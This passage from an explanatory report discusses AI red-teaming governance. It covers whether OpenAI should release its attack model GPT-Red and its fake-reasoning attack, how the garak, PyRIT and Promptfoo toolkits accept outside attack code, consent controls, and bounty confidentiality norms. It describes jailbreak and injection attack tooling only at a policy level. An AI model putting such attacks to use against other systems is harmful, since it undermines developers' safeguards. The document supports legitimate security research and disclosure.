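OpenAI could share some of GPT-Red's benefit without releasing the model. It has already described the fake-reasoning attack and published a sample injection. It could also let outside assessors run GPT-Red under supervision, give other developers the attacks that transfer to their models, or add attack types to Promptfoo once most developers have defences. Offering GPT-Red as a hosted service to verified customers would reach more people, but every customer would see successful attacks and could save them. Given what happened to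 the vending machine, keeping the model private looks right for now. There is much less reason to keep every attack it finds private, particularly those that OpenAI's own models already resist.

### How outside attacks get into the tools

A researcher who wants to publish an attack through one of the three main tools needs approval from that tool's maintainers. Anyone can submit a proposal to any of the three, and the maintainers expect new code to come with tests.

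| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NVIDIA-led project team | A member of Microsoft's AI Red Team | Promptfoo's maintainers |
| Legal step | A sign-off line on every commit | A contributor licence agreement for most changes | None in the contributing guide |
| Credit | A permanent place in the project's credits | Not specified | Not specified |

garak has the clearest rule about subject matter. It is a security toolkit, so an attack that only reveals bias or offensive content may be out of scope. Contributors have to explain what the attack adds and where the code came from if they didn't write it. The sign-off is conventionally a statement that they have the right to submit it.

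PyRIT has the most centralized control over merging, since Microsoft's *Contributing* allows only AI Red Team members to merge changes. They try to reply within a business day but don't guarantee it. If a contributor goes silent for two weeks, the maintainers may give the unfinished work, such as a new attack, to someone else. Microsoft's *Contribute with Git* adds that they may close a proposal that has waited more than a month for its author.

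In its guide, Promptfoo particularly welcomes bug fixes, documentation, connector updates, and features that make the tool easier to use. The guide has instructions for adding a connector or a new type of check, but none for adding an attack generator. That may be because most generators run on the company's servers, where outsiders can't edit them. Contributors don't have to disclose that they used AI to write code, but they must be able to explain the change and show that it works, and should answer honestly if a maintainer asks.

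None of these guides explains how to decide whether an attack is too dangerous to include. The maintainers presumably use their judgement, which is workable while most submissions adapt published research but would offer little protection if someone submitted an unpublished universal jailbreak.

Promptfoo has one control on the use of its attacks, which is to record users' consent to its harmful-content generators. Its page on data handling doesn't give the wording that users agree to. The record can show only that a user accepted some terms, not that the target's owner agreed to the test. The attacks in garak and PyRIT are public code, so anyone could delete any consent step from their own copy.

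### What an owner can change alone

OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each control the written rules of their own tool and very little of the law or custom around it. For OpenAI, the division looks like this:

| Norm | Kind | Can OpenAI change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only what you own or may test | Law and contract | No |
| Other developers' terms on testing | Contract | No |
| Confidentiality in OpenAI's own bounties | Contract | Yes, for new participants |
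| Who may merge code into Promptfoo, and how it gives credit | Written project rule | Yes, but not for forks |
| Consent for hosted harmful-content tests | Written project rule | Yes |
| Use of attacks already published under the MIT licence | Legal licence | No |
| Whether to release GPT-Red or its attacks | Company decision | Yes |
| Private report, embargo, then publication | Custom | No |

An NDA can replace the custom in the last row for people who sign it, but many researchers don't have to sign. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most reactions on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one user who was interested in the subject wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it. A developer that asks for too much secrecy may receive fewer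 reports and learn about flaws from public posts on social media instead.
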